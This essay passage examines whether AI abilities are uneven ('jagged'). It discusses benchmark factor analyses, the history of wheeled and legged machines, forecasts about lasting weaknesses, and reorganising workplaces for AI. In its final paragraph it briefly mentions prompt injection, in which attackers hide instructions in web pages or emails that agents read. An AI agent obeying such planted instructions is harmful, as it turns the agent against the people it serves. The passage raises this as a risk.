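Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for a general factor more directly, using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of test scores that accounts for the most variation between models. That sum accounted for about half the variation and had positive weights on all the main tests. A second sum, which accounted for much less, separated out models that were good at acting as agents but worse at vision and advanced mathematics. These were Anthropic's Claude models, hence "Claudiness".

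This pattern may arise because one underlying ability improves everything, or because developers work separately on many abilities, since customers want them all. Epoch AI regards the Claude pattern as slight evidence for the second explanation. If that explanation is right, a model's strengths and weaknesses depend largely on where its developer spends money, much as vehicles improved on roads while engineers neglected open country.

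Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found an even stronger general factor, which explained 90 per cent of the variation among 19 models on five tests, compared with a typical 40 to 60 per cent in human intelligence tests. On a set of four tests, the figure peaked at 92 per cent for models from March 2023 to March 2024. It fell to 64 per cent for those released after September 2024, with the arrival of models that reason at length before answering. This might mean that AI is becoming more specialised, but the last group contains only four models, and Krakauer says the result needs more data.

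A general factor, however strong, does not show that AI has an even profile compared with people. Suppose three successive models score 1, 2 and 3 standard deviations above the human average in mathematics, and 3, 2 and 1 below it in visual reasoning. Their scores rise together perfectly, so one factor explains all the differences between them. Yet each model is four standard deviations better at mathematics than at visual reasoning, relative to people. Correlations depend only on how the models differ from each other, so they stay the same whatever the human average is.

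The objection weakens the claim that a record in one task is a poor guide to performance on other tasks. A model that breaks a record in mathematics will probably also beat its predecessors at programming and answering science questions. But we can't tell from the record whether the model has overtaken people at those tasks.

### Gaps that close quickly

The legged robots also provide an objection, because they lagged behind people for decades and then more than halved their time for 100 metres in a single year. A weakness in AI could disappear as quickly, and some already have. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored below the human average on the visual puzzles, but its successor scored above it. In July 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation reported a score of 97.5 per cent for Claude Opus 5, which would give a z of 1.46 by the same formula.

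Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, explains such jumps in One Useful Thing's *The Shape of AI*. He borrows the term "reverse salient" from Thomas Hughes, a historian of electrical power, for the one weak part that holds back a system. AI models could already summarise a book well, but they had to write code to turn the summary into slides, and the slides were dull. Once Google had a model that could draw a whole slide as a picture, the summaries became good presentations almost at once. Fast simulators and motors with low gear ratios did something similar for legged robots.

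This objection shows that the history of walking machines can't be used to predict that a particular weakness in AI will last for decades. It weakens the claim that AI will be uneven at any given time less, because the robots have caught up with animals on a track but not on natural ground.

### Different machines and a single case

A single machine can have uneven abilities, just as a single AI model can. A car is excellent on a motorway and useless in a boulder field, and BP2 can sprint in a straight line but was not built to turn. The different strengths of a train and a walking robot are unsurprising, because they are separate machines.

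A single AI network can be uneven even on a small, controlled task. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) describes a network that learned to sort game-like boards into categories. Sorting them correctly required working out certain sums. One of these sums could be read from the network's internal signals on 97 to 98 per cent of boards, yet the network still made mistakes, mostly near the values where the category changes. Gaps in the training examples could not explain all of this, because some differences appeared between networks trained on identical data.

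There are two reasons to expect AI to be less uneven than machines for land transport. Training a model on one task can improve it at another, whereas a bigger boiler did not help a machine choose footholds. An AI system can also pass work to other programs, such as a calculator or a search engine, and Morris and colleagues note that this could substantially change its profile of abilities.

The objection that locomotion is a single case is harder to answer. Trains, cars and legged robots share much of the same history, so they are not three independent cases. Comparisons of other technologies with living things give mixed results, and in flight, whether machines or animals rank higher depends on the measure. Locomotion also attracts attention because the split is so striking, which is the bias Narayanan found in discussions of Moravec's paradox. One case can show that a lasting split is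 possible and suggest what might cause it, but estimating how likely such a split is in AI requires evidence from AI itself.

### Will AI stay uneven?

The term "jagged frontier" dates from a 2023 study of office work by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Mollick and others. They found that how hard a task seemed to people was a poor guide to whether AI could do it. Mollick still expects AI to be uneven, partly because language models do not permanently learn from new tasks as people do. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on this ability. Morris and colleagues also think the unevenness will probably last.

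Toner is more tentative. She accepts that AI may eventually beat people at most or all tasks, and that it could be very disruptive before then. But she argues that the order in which abilities arrive matters, because it determines who gains and loses power along the way. She also thinks physical work will lag. Even a scientist who advises a laboratory by video may rely on decades of experience handling equipment, which a model does not have.

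Others expect the unevenness to fade. One argument is that AI will learn to do AI research and then repair its own weaknesses. The rejected papers suggest that research is one of those weaknesses, at least for the models that Kirgis and colleagues tested. But the agents could already do the engineering, so they may not need to choose good research questions if people do that for them.

Mollick describes a different argument by the writer Tomas Pueyo, that AI will eventually do better than humans even at the things it does relatively badly, because human ability is roughly fixed while AI improves quickly. This would not make AI equally strong across tasks. Gemini 3 Pro scored above the human average on both tests in the table, but its lead was much larger in mathematics. Pueyo can therefore be right about a model's worst score while those who expect lasting unevenness are right about the spread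 between its scores.

The argument from locomotion is that AI will be worse than people at some tasks and far better at others. That conclusion is reasonable for the present and the near future. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes it as uncertain whether AI's current weaknesses will be resolved by 2030, and the history of wheels and legs gives no good reason to be more confident either way.

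### Building roads for AI

Engineers built railways and roads instead of waiting for a machine that could walk wherever a horse could. Organisations can likewise change their work to make it easier for AI to do.

In an example from Mollick, researchers used GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, to reproduce and update 12 Cochrane reviews, detailed summaries of the evidence on medical questions. The system did in two days what they estimated was 12 work-years of work, and it was more accurate than the human reviewers. But it could not open supplementary files or email scientists to ask for unpublished data, so a person still had to handle a small number of cases. If medical journals required all data in a standard file that a program could open, most of that difficulty would disappear without any improvement in the model.

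Some forecasters expect "drop-in remote workers", AI systems that could take over an office job without any change to the workplace. In transport, the counterpart would be a machine that can walk over any ground, and roads and railways came before any such machine. Toner doubts that drop-in workers will arrive before AI has transformed workplaces in other ways, and expects organisations that quickly change how they work to have an advantage.

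Roads are expensive, however, and worth building only where there is enough traffic. Toner describes a colleague at Georgetown who manages grants through several awkward websites. The guidance is sometimes out of date, and exceptions depend on knowing whom to ask. The university could put the current rules in one place and let a program submit the forms. But a system built for Georgetown's rules would be little use elsewhere, so the work might cost more than it saved. An insurer that handles a million similar claims a year has a much better reason to reorganise.

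Some obstacles would remain even then. Many AI agents are vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that the agent reads. Tidier forms don't solve this, just as a smooth road doesn't help much if somebody keeps putting rocks on it. Clinical trials also take time no matter how quickly AI finds promising drugs, because doctors have to recruit patients, treat them and wait for the results.
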